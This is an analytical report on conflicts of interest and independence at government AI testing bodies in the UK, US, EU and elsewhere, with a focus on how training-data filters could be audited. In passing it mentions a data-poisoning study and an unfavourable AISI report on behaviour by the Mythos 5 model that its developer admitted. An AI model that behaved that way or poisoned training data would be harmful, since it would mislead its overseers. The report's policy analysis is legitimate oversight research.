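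AISI has not said who sits on the Selection Board. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says an expert advisory board leads the project, and one of that board's seven members, Sydney Levine, is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The published rules don't give the advisory board a vote on grants.

Isaac's promise suggests that the DeepMind research will be published, but publication is less certain for work funded through the Alignment Project. Applicants to the project asked whether they would need approval to publish. AISI replied that any restrictions would depend on the project and the source of its money, and that investments by venture capital funds might raise questions of commercial secrecy. This reply leaves unclear whether a grant holder who discovered a weakness in a funder's models could publish it.

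### Staff who have worked for developers

AISI recruits from the companies it tests. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, led the governance team at OpenAI, and one of its research directors, Pawan Mudigonda, was a research scientist at Google DeepMind. More than 100 technical staff have backgrounds in companies, universities and non-profits. According to a Bloomberg column carried by Mint in September 2026, they include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut to join.

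Someone who has worked on a developer's pretraining could help audit its filtering, because they would know which records the company keeps and at which stages staff might add text that no filter has checked. But they may also have friends on the team being audited, or have made some of the decisions under review. Employees of AI companies often receive shares, and an auditor who still held them would profit from a favourable report.

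The AI Security Institute lists its leaders' previous employers on its website, but doesn't say there whether staff must sell shares in a developer or stay out of tests of a company they used to work for. Without published rules, outsiders can't tell whether the institute manages these conflicts well or ignores them.

Staff moves from AISI to developers could do more harm than moves the other way, because a tester who hopes to join a company has something to gain from its good opinion, while one who has left has already given up its salary. Developers pay more than AISI, which makes AISI's recruits from industry look public-spirited but also gives them a reason to go back. The usual remedies are to make officials wait before joining a company they have dealt with, and to require them to report job offers and withdraw from work on the company concerned.

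According to the column in Mint, AISI's staff are bound by strict non-disclosure agreements. Developers would be unlikely to show AISI unreleased models without some promise of secrecy. But an employee who thought a manager had softened a report to please a developer might be unable to say so in public. Such agreements need an exception for reporting misconduct, ideally to someone outside the institute.

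Senior appointments can raise conflict-of-interest questions, as a dispute at another public body shows. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) invests public money in ambitious research and doesn't test AI models. In 2026 its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter of 4 September to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

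Onwurah asked what assessment had taken place before the government agreed to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether the government would ever consider a conflict too serious for recusal, in which the person steps aside from particular decisions. Recusal works when the conflict affects a few decisions, but it works badly for the head of an organisation, who still sets priorities and promotes staff after stepping aside from decisions about one company.

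The case is not direct evidence about AISI, and nobody has accused Clifford of misusing information. ARIA and AISI have one connection through the Alignment Project, which ARIA and Anthropic both fund. Onwurah's questions would apply more strongly to an institute that handled a developer's secret models, and more strongly still to one that inspected the developer's training corpus.

### Scarce expertise as a defence

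Few people outside the large developers have trained a large language model. An institute that refused to work with those developers or hire their staff would be more independent but less competent, and an incompetent auditor can pass a bad filter even if it is unbiased. AISI's ties to developers can also be defended on the grounds that it is publicly funded. The column in Mint argues that AISI is a good candidate to evaluate developers because, as a state body, it has no commercial conflicts of interest. The column also contrasts AISI's budget with that of its American equivalent, which is about $10 million a year.

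The defence that AISI needs developers' expertise is stronger for hiring than for joint research. In the poisoning study, Anthropic's staff ran the experiments that required the most computing, while AISI's staff saved money by starting from an existing EleutherAI model. But AISI had already taken part in pretraining experiments of similar size, in the filtering study, without a developer it tests as co-author. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so each of the poisoning study's largest models (13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens) took about a tenth less computing than a model in the filtering study (6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens). The poisoning study needed nine of these largest models, so Anthropic's help may have made it quicker or cheaper, but AISI had other ways to get the expertise.

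Public funding means AISI's salaries don't depend on developers, but it doesn't remove every conflict of interest. The ministers who provide the money also want investment from Google and cheaper public services that run on Gemini, so they have reasons to keep the company happy.

### What would count as evidence of influence

None of these ties proves that a developer has influenced a test. A favourable report on a partner's model wouldn't prove it either, because the model might be good, and an unfavourable report wouldn't rule it out. AISI published its unfavourable account of Mythos 5 within a year of its joint paper with Anthropic, which is good evidence that the partnership didn't stop it from publishing criticism. But Anthropic had already admitted much of the behaviour, so the report would have been hard to soften.

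AISI's reports cover too few models to show reliably whether it is more lenient with its partners than with other developers. If AISI found serious problems in 9 of 15 models from companies with no ties to it (60%) and in about 45% of 15 models from its partners, the gap would be 15 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of such a gap from chance alone, would be √(0.6 × 0.4/15 + 0.45 × 0.55/15), or about 18 points. The gap would have to reach about 35 points before anyone could confidently rule out chance, so a real leniency of 15 points, which would be serious, would probably go unnoticed.

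There are also few developers without ties to AISI to use as a comparison. Anthropic is a co-author and a donor, Google DeepMind is a research partner, and OpenAI and Microsoft are donors. Developers without such ties may make weaker models or use different safeguards, which would affect the results whether or not AISI was lenient.

Records of how AISI reached its conclusions would be more revealing. AISI writes its test plans before it receives a model, so an outside reviewer could check whether staff dropped a planned test or relaxed a threshold after seeing the results. The reviewer could also compare the draft AISI sent to the developer with the published report, and count the hours testers spent attacking each company's model. If testers spent half as long on a research partner's safeguards as on other companies', without a technical reason, the partner would have had an easier test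 even if everything in the report was true.

The reviewer would need the panel's scores, the funders' scores and the final decision on each grant application, to see whether a company's low score had led to the rejection of one that the panel rated highly. The most useful staff record would list which employees tested which company, with their previous employers, their shareholdings and any job they took afterwards. AISI could give all of this to a parliamentary committee or the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, without publishing a developer's secrets.

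Another laboratory could also repeat a sample of the tests. If it had the same access and regularly found faults that AISI had missed in partners' models, but not in other developers' models, that would be strong evidence of leniency. For a filter audit, the second laboratory would draw its own sample from the text that the filter had kept and label it without seeing AISI's labels. If AISI's staff had been more willing to call borderline documents harmless when the corpus belonged to a partner, they would have labelled a smaller share of that partner's documents harmful than the second laboratory did.

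## The United States: testing and research under one agreement

The US AI Safety Institute, the American counterpart of AISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that combined testing with joint research. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The institute's staff tested companies' models, worked with the companies to make those models safer, and wrote guidance for the companies to follow. The institute has since changed its name twice, but it still does all three.

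### The agreements of 2024

Each company signed its own memorandum of understanding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would get access to major new models before and after their public release. It would also research with each company how to evaluate models and reduce their risks. The institute planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with the UK's AISI.

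*OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so the institute depended on the companies' willingness to keep taking part. Joint research probably helped, because a developer that gets useful advice from government scientists has a reason to share its next model with them.

The institute risks testing its own advice, as AISI does when it tests a safeguard it helped to strengthen. From the start, the American agreements provided for both joint work and repeated access.

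OpenAI also hoped to influence the rules. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told Jackson that the company looked forward to working with the institute "to inform safety best practices and standards for AI models". Standards agencies routinely consult industry, so this was not improper, but a developer that helps write a standard will probably find it easier to meet.

### The agreements of 2026

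By May 2026 the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports. On 5 May it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the number of partner developers to five.

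The new agreements also combine testing before release with research. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the commerce secretary has made CAISI industry's main contact in government for testing, joint research and developing best practices. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased. Developers often supplied models with reduced or removed safeguards, and experts from other agencies could take part.

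The agreements also support testing in classified settings, which could help with a weapons-related filter. But NIST's announcement doesn't mention training corpora, filters or training records.

CAISI also had a partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, under a different kind of agreement, a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), which lets the government and a company do research together. The partners announced the partnership in February 2025, and its first result came out in late October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. That result was DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. The government chose the subject of the questions.

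Scale tested about 30 models on the questions. The models were right about half the time, and the best scored about 67%. Even when a model identified a possible harmful use for a question, it usually answered. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that the test's developers had kept the data out of circulation so that models couldn't have been trained on it.

An auditor of a chemistry filter could use private questions like these. But Scale also builds tests for private customers, so the government would need to make sure the questions never reach a developer through that business.

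### Guidance from the same agency

NIST's guidance on AI is voluntary, but it can still become the standard by which people judge a company. Customers may ask suppliers to follow it, and an auditor who needs criteria may adopt it because nothing better exists. If the American centre assessed a developer against NIST's guidance, it would be using its own criteria, so a developer that met them all and still produced a dangerous model would embarrass the centre too.

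The most relevant guidance is NIST AI 800-1, on the risk that people will deliberately misuse advanced models. The US AI Safety Institute published the first draft in July 2024, about a month before it announced the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A NIST bulletin announcing the agreements also reminded readers of the draft.

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society commented on the first draft. The second draft followed in January 2025 and added appendices on biological, chemical and cyber risks. A March 2026 update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) describes the guide as a draft that was still current in August 2025.

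The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) includes filtering in a table of possible safeguards. Developers can remove training examples that might give a model dangerous abilities, "such as biological sequence data". That example suits protein and genome models better than language models, which learn biology from text. The entry doesn't define hazardous text or set a target for recall.

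The draft's advice on openness goes further, recommending that developers publish regular reports that include their data sources and filtering criteria, "when possible". This would be an improvement, since none of the four large developers that O'Brien's team looked at in 2025 had given precise details of its filtering. But an auditor could use a developer's criteria only to judge whether its definition of hazardous text was sound, not to determine how much the filter missed or whether the developer ran it on the final corpus.

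The institute also advised developers to gather evidence that a safeguard works before they rely on it, for example by having a red team attack it. With a filter, the red team would attack the finished model, so it would test only whether the model lacks the knowledge the filter was meant to keep out. The draft's general recommendations on safeguards and transparency don't include having an outsider compare the filter with the corpus and the training logs.

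Another recommendation is that developers avoid overlap between a model's training data and the data used to evaluate it, and measure any that remains. This is sensible for ordinary tests but could mislead someone checking a filter, because a filter built from WMDP's papers also tends to reduce overlap with WMDP's questions. The developer could then report little overlap and a low WMDP score, and both would look reassuring even if the filter had missed other kinds of hazardous text.

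Parts of the draft would help an auditor. The institute recommended that testers train a model further if that brings out more of its abilities, and that they account for attackers who have more time or money than the testers. It also suggested that a company might share sensitive documentation only with national security authorities. A developer could show government specialists the criteria of a weapons filter this way without publishing them.

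### Partners' models and Chinese models

The centre also tests foreign models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, so the centre can test those models without the developers' cooperation. In some ways this gives its staff more freedom than they have under an agreement with an American company that keeps its weights private.

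| | Closed model from a partner | Open-weight model from China |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Yes, if the developer supplies the model | No |
| Testing without safeguards | Often | Yes, after further training to remove refusals |
| Retraining on hazardous text | Only if the developer allows it | Yes, on the government's own computers |
| Corpus, filter and training logs | Only if the developer shows them | Only what the developer has published |

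Open weights are better than most voluntary access for testing how quickly a model relearns hazardous material. Testers can also rewrite the weights before training, as Rosati and colleagues did. They can do both in secret and without asking the developer.

An agreement can also affect what the centre publishes. Developers give testers access one release at a time, under non-disclosure agreements, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. The centre needs no such agreement to test a model that anyone can download, so it is freer to publish an unfavourable report about it.

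For the same reason, the centre's published reports could be harsher about Chinese models even if its staff were impartial. Suppose an American partner's model and a Chinese model each have ten serious faults. The centre privately tells the partner about all ten, and the partner fixes six before release. Reports on the released models would then list four faults in the American model and ten in the Chinese one. The comparison would be accurate for someone choosing between the two, but poor evidence of how careful each company had been without the government's help.

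The centre has reasons to favour American companies. NIST says its agreements with them also help the government understand "the state of international AI competition". The Commerce Department exists to promote economic growth, and Transformer points out that this goal could sometimes conflict with safety. To rule out favouritism, the centre would have to test American and Chinese models on the same questions, spend the same effort attacking each, and publish both sets of results.

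Outsiders can't make that comparison for recent models, because in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments. Developers' reports also contain little about CAISI's work. OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. Transformer takes this as a sign that AISI has been better at the work. Some of CAISI's findings may be classified, which could also explain the difference.

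### Money, staff and political control

Transformer puts CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Congress appropriated $10 million of that, and the rest is this year's half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. AISI has almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff. But CAISI's staff include some of the strongest technical experts in Washington, among them Paul Christiano, who used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI.

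That budget has to cover tests of five companies' models and of foreign models, as well as joint research and guidance. A filter audit would add a large expense, and an institute with few biosecurity experts would have to take them off other work to do it.

Political pressure on the centre has been easier to see than pressure from developers. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Transformer reported that people attributed this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The following month the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the Google, Microsoft and xAI agreements without explanation.

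The centre's findings also had little effect on the government's June order suspending foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its staff seem to have tested Mythos days before Anthropic shut it off, and its director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's abilities. But Transformer attributes the decision to a struggle among senior officials and business leaders. Neither the government nor the companies are legally required to act on what the centre finds.

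By October 2026 the centre had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the administration adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. It still had a role in the government's arrangements for testing models before release. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cites a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House.

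They would report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department made the move necessary.

Closer ties to the White House could give the centre's findings more influence, but could also make it harder for testers to contradict a decision their superiors had already made. Cairncross's office reportedly asked companies to withhold new models from Britain. If the centre's staff later found that a model he wanted to restrict was harmless, they would report that finding to him.

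### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) reproduces its four commitments:

1. Each company will have internal controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, including in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity.
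2. An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls "are operating as intended".
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive the reports.

The third commitment is the closest American policy has come to the kind of audit a filter needs, but an auditor could satisfy it without learning much about how well a filter works. If a company set out to delete every document with a classifier score above 0.9, the auditor could confirm that it had done so on the right corpus. The control would be operating as intended even if half the hazardous documents scored below 0.9. The commitment doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the company chose a sensible definition or threshold.

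The four commitments don't mention CAISSI, and their wording leaves open whether it could serve as an external evaluator. In a Project Syndicate article carried by the Slovenian newspaper Delo, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin note that the accord seems to leave most safety testing to the companies. They add that it doesn't require companies to notify regulators of safety problems and sets no deadlines for reporting them. Meta's chief executive signed the accord, but Meta is not one of the five developers with which NIST has announced a testing agreement.

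Days later, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the government's work on AI, including its dealings with developers. Its four named leaders come from the intelligence services, the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department, according to Republic World's *Trump Announces Creation of Super Intelligence Force*. The force reports to the president and his chief of staff. Lee and Hedlin write that it is developing ways to report hacks and other incidents but is not a regulator, so the force can't give CAISSI the legal powers it lacks.

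### Safeguards between the roles

NIST describes its testing, research and guidance work as one programme. Neither its announcement of the 2024 agreements nor the one from May 2026 mentions a rule separating the people who test a company's model from those who do research with the company or write guidance. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that it edited the day after the agreement, lists research, testing, standards and the application of best practices in one sentence.

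The guidance has some protection. NIST publishes its drafts, and the public can request comments on AI 800-1 under the Freedom of Information Act, so a researcher could find out whether a developer had asked NIST to weaken a recommendation on filtering and whether the next draft weakened it. Tests have no comparable protection, because outsiders can't see what the centre told a developer and, since June, can't read its assessments.

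Fenkell says that in the work with Scale, the company builds the tests, and the government analyses the results and makes policy. This keeps Scale out of the final decision, but it doesn't separate the centre's research from its testing, because staff who helped design a benchmark may later have to decide whether a poor result reflects a bad model or a bad question.

NIST's own advice to developers could provide a stricter safeguard. In AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommended choosing red teams partly for their independence from the developer and their "lack of incentives that conflict with their red-teaming goal". CAISI could apply this to itself by keeping staff who work with a company on a safeguard off the team that attacks that safeguard. This might slow the work because CAISI's staff is small, but evaluators from other agencies already take part in some tests and could fill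 some of the places.

Elham Tabassi, formerly NIST's chief adviser on AI, is one of the critics of combining these roles. She co-wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article with Vinh Nguyen and Kat Duffy in July 2026, in response to plans for a new American standards body for advanced AI, partly modelled on the industry-funded one that oversees stockbrokers. They argue that such a body should separate three functions from the start: writing safety specifications, building shared testing tools, and evaluating models. In their view, industry money could pay for the tools but should have no influence on the specifications.

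Public money pays for CAISI's core work, so funding is less of a problem than that proposal predicted. But one office handles both specification and evaluation, and it does research with the companies concerned. The proposal also warns that an independent body without guaranteed access can examine only what companies choose to show it. Splitting CAISI in two would therefore leave its testers as dependent on developers as before.

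In the May 2026 announcement, Fall argued that the collaborations helped the centre expand its work at a critical time and that understanding advanced AI required "independent, rigorous measurement science". The argument has some merit, because people who have tested many models are more likely to write practical guidance and may notice when an existing recommendation doesn't work. It is less convincing as a defence of independence, because Fall didn't explain how the centre prevents its other relationships with a company from affecting its tests.

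A bill in Congress, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the centre's duties into law, raise its budget to $20 million and order a study of moving it out of NIST, according to Transformer. Moving it could separate model testing from the agency that writes the standards, if the guidance staff stayed at NIST. The centre's agreements with developers would still combine testing with joint research unless it renegotiated them again.

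## How the European Union and other countries divide the two roles

The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has the legal powers that AISI and the American centre lack. Since August 2026 it has enforced the EU's AI Act against companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can require a company to let it test a model, and can fine a company that refuses. A developer could avoid the Office by keeping a model off the European market, but otherwise the Office doesn't depend on developers' goodwill. But it also develops the methods it uses to judge them, often with outside help, so it still faces a form of self-review.

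### A regulator that writes its own tests

The European Commission's recruitment notice *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes the Office as designing "the tools, methodologies and evaluation framework" for enforcing the AI Act. It also lists the Office's powers to demand information, order corrective action and impose fines. The Office's technology specialists may develop benchmarks, run evaluations and investigate possible infringements. One person could therefore write a test, run it on a company's model and help build the case against that company.

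The new staff will mainly join two units, one for regulation and compliance and one for AI safety. The Office could divide the two roles between these units, but the notice doesn't commit it to doing so. The Commission expects to hire about 40 people for enforcement in 2027, which would be a large addition. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that the Office has just over 140 staff, including just over 40 in its safety unit. Strictly separating the roles is hard with so few specialists.

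Writing a test creates a different bias from helping to develop a safeguard. AISI helped to develop filtering, so if it judged its own work leniently, it would favour developers that filter. The Office writes tests, so it might be reluctant to admit their flaws. If a benchmark left out some kind of hazardous knowledge, the Office would have to admit its mistake before it could catch the models that had wrongly passed. The same reluctance could keep it from correcting a test that was too harsh, which would hurt developers.

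The Office has a closer link to filtering through the code of practice for general-purpose models, which outside experts drafted in 2025 in a process the Office ran. Companies can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, and the code lists filtering training data as an example of a safeguard. If the Office found that a company's filter didn't work, that would cast some doubt on a code the Office helped produce, but only a little, because the code offers filtering as one option and doesn't endorse any particular filter.

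The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, does some of the Office's research and commissions more from outside experts. It published a collection of outside studies on how to judge a model by its computing power, generality, capability, behaviour, reach and risks, and expected the findings to inform regulation under the Act (Joint Research Centre, 2025). *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), one of the studies, concerns the abilities that bring a model under the Act's stricter rules.

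The Office and the research centre also co-wrote a paper in *Science* on how evaluations can reveal risks without burdening companies too much, according to the Joint Research Centre's *New paper in Science* (2026). The Office may later have to decide whether a company tested its model enough, and a company it ruled against could cite the paper in its defence. Publishing a view in advance limits the regulator's freedom, but it lets outsiders check whether the regulator applies the same standard to everyone.

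### Contractors who write the tests and run them

The Office also buys technical work. It planned a €9,080,000 tender in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the lots each cover one kind of risk, namely loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, sociotechnical risks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The consultancy Technopolis Group announced in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* that it had won the sociotechnical work.

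The weapons lot went to a consortium led by FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation. In *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), its staff list what the consortium will do over three years:

- hold workshops with the Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds
- develop evaluation tools and standard ways of reporting the results
- test models by attacking them, to see how far they could help someone build a weapon
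- brief the Commission on new models, incidents and safeguards

The Commission still makes the legal decision, but the contractor helps decide what counts as dangerous, writes the tests and runs them. A mistake at the start can pass through every later stage. Suppose the workshops consider people who learn from research papers but overlook those who learn from informal laboratory notes. The benchmark might then have no questions about what the notes contain, and the people attacking the model might not look for it. The model could pass every stage, and the agreement between stages would make the result look more reliable than it was.

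This is the problem that arises when a filter and its auditor both rely on WMDP, and hiring a contractor doesn't solve it. The Commission would need someone outside the consortium to review the risk model, preferably before the consortium builds tests on it.

The tasks in the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice include new evaluation tools "private to the Commission", which helps because a developer couldn't use them to build its filter. Contractors must also keep the material private, including from any developers they work for.

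But the Commission won't rely only on private tests. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation in the FAR.AI consortium, says it will adapt existing tests, such as its Virology Capabilities Test, and write new ones to cover gaps. It will also measure how well human experts do on the tests, so the Office can compare their scores with a model's.

These contracts are for measuring danger, and the descriptions from the Commission, FAR.AI and SecureBio don't mention checking a company's training corpus against its filter. The work would therefore mainly help an auditor check whether the AI model lacks hazardous knowledge. The risk models might also help define hazardous text, if their makers turned the scenarios into lists of what a filter should remove.

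### The scientific panel

The third source of technical help is a panel of 60 outside experts, which the European Commission appointed in June 2026, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Members serve renewable two-year terms. Most are academics, and the rest work for independent research groups, civil society groups or organisations linked to the public sector.

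The panel also has both roles. According to the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025), its tasks include helping to develop benchmarks and other evaluation methods and advising on which models should come under the stricter rules. If a majority of its members agree, it can also send the Office a formal alert about a model that may pose a serious risk across the EU. The panel can't impose anything on a developer, but its advice could lead to an investigation.

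The Commission wanted panel members with expertise in filters, data cleaning and the preparation of training data, among other subjects. Some members may therefore have worked on filtering methods, and one of them might advise on a developer's filter. Of the arrangements compared here, the panel has the most detailed conflict-of-interest rules for such a case.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars members from being employed by an AI provider during their term, or from having a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members must also declare any interest that might compromise their independence, or that others might reasonably think compromises it. The requirement to declare perceived conflicts resembles the accountants' idea of independence in appearance.

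On the declaration form, candidates for the panel list their employment, consultancy, advisory posts and research support over the past five years, including support to the institution where they work. They also declare investments above a set value, intellectual property that the panel's work might affect, and relevant interests of their spouse, parents and children. The Commission publishes the forms of those it appoints.

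Declaring an interest doesn't automatically disqualify anyone. If the Commission decides there is a conflict, it can reject the candidate, or appoint them but keep them out of certain meetings, drafting work or votes.

### Whether the rules would catch the author of a method

Suppose a panel member co-wrote a published filtering method and has never taken money from a developer. A company adopts the method, and the Office asks the panel whether the company's filter is adequate. The member would pass the test of independence from providers. They would have to declare a patent on the method, but most academic methods are not patented. The form also has a question about posts in which the candidate defended an opinion in the field, which might or might not cover a research job.

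Only the form's last question, about anything else that others could see as undermining the candidate's independence, could cover the method. A careful candidate would mention it there, and the Commission could then keep them from drafting or voting on the opinion. But the rules don't name self-review, and a candidate who thinks of conflicts only as financial might not mention the method.

According to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025), an earlier draft required appointees to have no conflicts of interest, and the Commission narrowed this to independence from providers in the final version. Read literally, the draft could have excluded almost everyone who knows the subject, because most experts have some interest to declare.

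Before the Commission chose the panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) argued in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that the Commission should eliminate conflicts of interest, because AI companies had spent years funding academics and think tanks to influence regulators. ICCL also warned that companies could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not objectively impartial. It thought impartial experts would be easy to find, since the Commission and EU countries already fund the best academics.

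Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, disagrees about the supply of experts. In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) describes the pool of qualified evaluators as very limited and wants the rules to welcome people with industry experience. He and ICCL could both be right, because he was writing about experts who test models and ICCL was writing about experts who advise. Europe may have plenty of academics who can judge a report but few people who can attack a frontier model. A filter audit needs people who can attack a model, and they are more likely to have worked for developers or helped to invent the methods.

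ICCL is concerned only with industry influence. Its proposal to rely on publicly funded academics would not address self-review, because they also invent methods that they could be asked to review.

### Members who become evaluators

The Commission can also appoint outside experts to test a model on its behalf. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules, which took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission normally recruits experts through a public call, but it can appoint panel members directly. A panel member could therefore help design a benchmark as an adviser and later use it to judge a company's model.

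The panel's rules address only one effect of this overlap. Before appointing a member as an evaluator, the Commission must consider whether the appointment would affect any panel task the member is currently doing. If so, another member takes over that task. The rules don't require the Commission to consider whether the member's earlier advice would distort the evaluation, which is the concern with self-review.

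To judge whether an evaluator is independent, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources it shares with an AI provider, any contracts it has had with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and any earlier appointments to evaluate models for the Commission. This list does not include authorship of the method under test. However, the evaluator must make the same kind of declaration as a panel member, so the question about other interests could again lead it to disclose authorship.

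Uuk called the draft of these rules weaker than the rules at the EU's medicines and food safety agencies. He pointed out that a focus on contracts misses research funding, access to computing power and seats on advisory boards. He also criticised the lack of any duty to declare conflicts, and the Commission added one in the final version. The final article on evaluators' independence doesn't include his proposal to bar them from taking jobs with developers for 12 months after an appointment, so an evaluator may still hope for a job with the company whose model they are testing.

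A developer may object that an evaluator lacks the required independence or expertise, and the Commission may dismiss the evaluator if the developer clearly proves it. Developers have a strong incentive to use this right against harsh evaluators but not lenient ones. The article gives no similar right to anyone else, such as another company, a researcher or a consumer group, though any of them could write to the Commission.

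Some panel members already have ties to the Office's contractors. Adam Gleave, a co-founder of FAR.AI, is on the European Commission's list of members. If the Office asked the panel to assess the weapons tests, he should recuse himself. FAR.AI isn't an AI provider, so the ban on working for providers doesn't apply, but members must declare employment by a non-profit. The list also includes a Marius Hobbhahn, who is probably the first author of the study on high-impact capabilities. If so, he might be asked to advise on applying his own proposal.

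The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre jointly run the panel's secretariat, which identifies conflicts of interest and decides how to handle them, so the Office helps to judge the independence of its own advisers. It has a reason to be strict, because a court might overturn a decision based on biased advice, but it also needs the experts' help. The Commission decides whether to renew the experts' terms, so a member who often criticised the Office's methods might worry about reappointment. Publishing the declarations gives some protection, because journalists and developers can look for conflicts that the secretariat missed.

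### Institutes in other countries

Singapore goes furthest in placing research and assurance in separate institutions. In 2024 it made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute. A government agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, and the AI Verify Foundation it set up do much of the country's practical work on testing. In a 2025 pilot, they matched companies using AI with specialist testing firms. Under a similar arrangement, the university could develop a method and a private firm could apply it. However, the agency also helped fund the university centre, and companies joined the pilot voluntarily. The pilot tested finished applications, which is very different from inspecting a frontier developer's training data.

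France created its institute, INESIA, in January 2025 by linking four existing state bodies, without giving it a separate legal identity. Inria does computer science research, LNE is the national measurement and testing laboratory, ANSSI is the cybersecurity agency, and PEReN provides technical help to regulators. France could ask LNE to check a method that Inria had developed. Because the two have separate managers and staff, the check would be more independent than one done by another team in the same office, though the same government officials steer the joint programme. However France divides the roles, the AI Office has the power to enforce the AI Act against suppliers of general-purpose models.

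South Korea assigns testing and enforcement to different bodies. Its AI safety institute opened in November 2024 inside the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded body that also develops AI technology. The science ministry enforces the country's main AI law, which took effect in January 2026. A company could therefore dispute the institute's findings before the ministry acted on them. But the institute would have a conflict of interest if it had to test a model or safeguard that its parent body had developed.

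Japan set up its institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, and later that year published guides to evaluating AI systems and testing them with simulated attacks. Companies can follow the guides themselves, so the institute influences far more tests than it could run itself. Japan's 2025 AI law has no fines for developers.

Canada's institute, launched in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, is mainly a research programme. Some of the money goes to academics through CIFAR, a research organisation, and some to projects at the National Research Council. The institute seldom judges other organisations' work, so it faces little conflict between the roles of research partner and auditor. Australia announced its institute in November 2025, as part of the industry department, to test advanced AI and advise existing regulators, which keep their own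 legal powers.

### Second opinions from other institutes

If one institute is too involved with a method to judge it independently, another could repeat the work. Suppose two institutes each miss 20% of faulty filters. If their mistakes were independent, together they would miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If they used the same test and made the same mistakes, they would still miss 20%, so the second institute's agreement would add no assurance.

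The institutes have tested models together since November 2024, when they formed an international network. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. A larger group tested AI agents in 2025. The institutes used these exercises mainly to compare methods and find out why testers get different results from the same model. The exercises are useful for learning how much a score depends on the tester, but the institutes didn't use them to judge developers.

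The American and British institutes came closer to providing a second opinion in late 2024, when they tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release. Their separate, complementary tests covered more risks than one institute could have covered alone, but they weren't a full second opinion because the two institutes didn't answer the same question.

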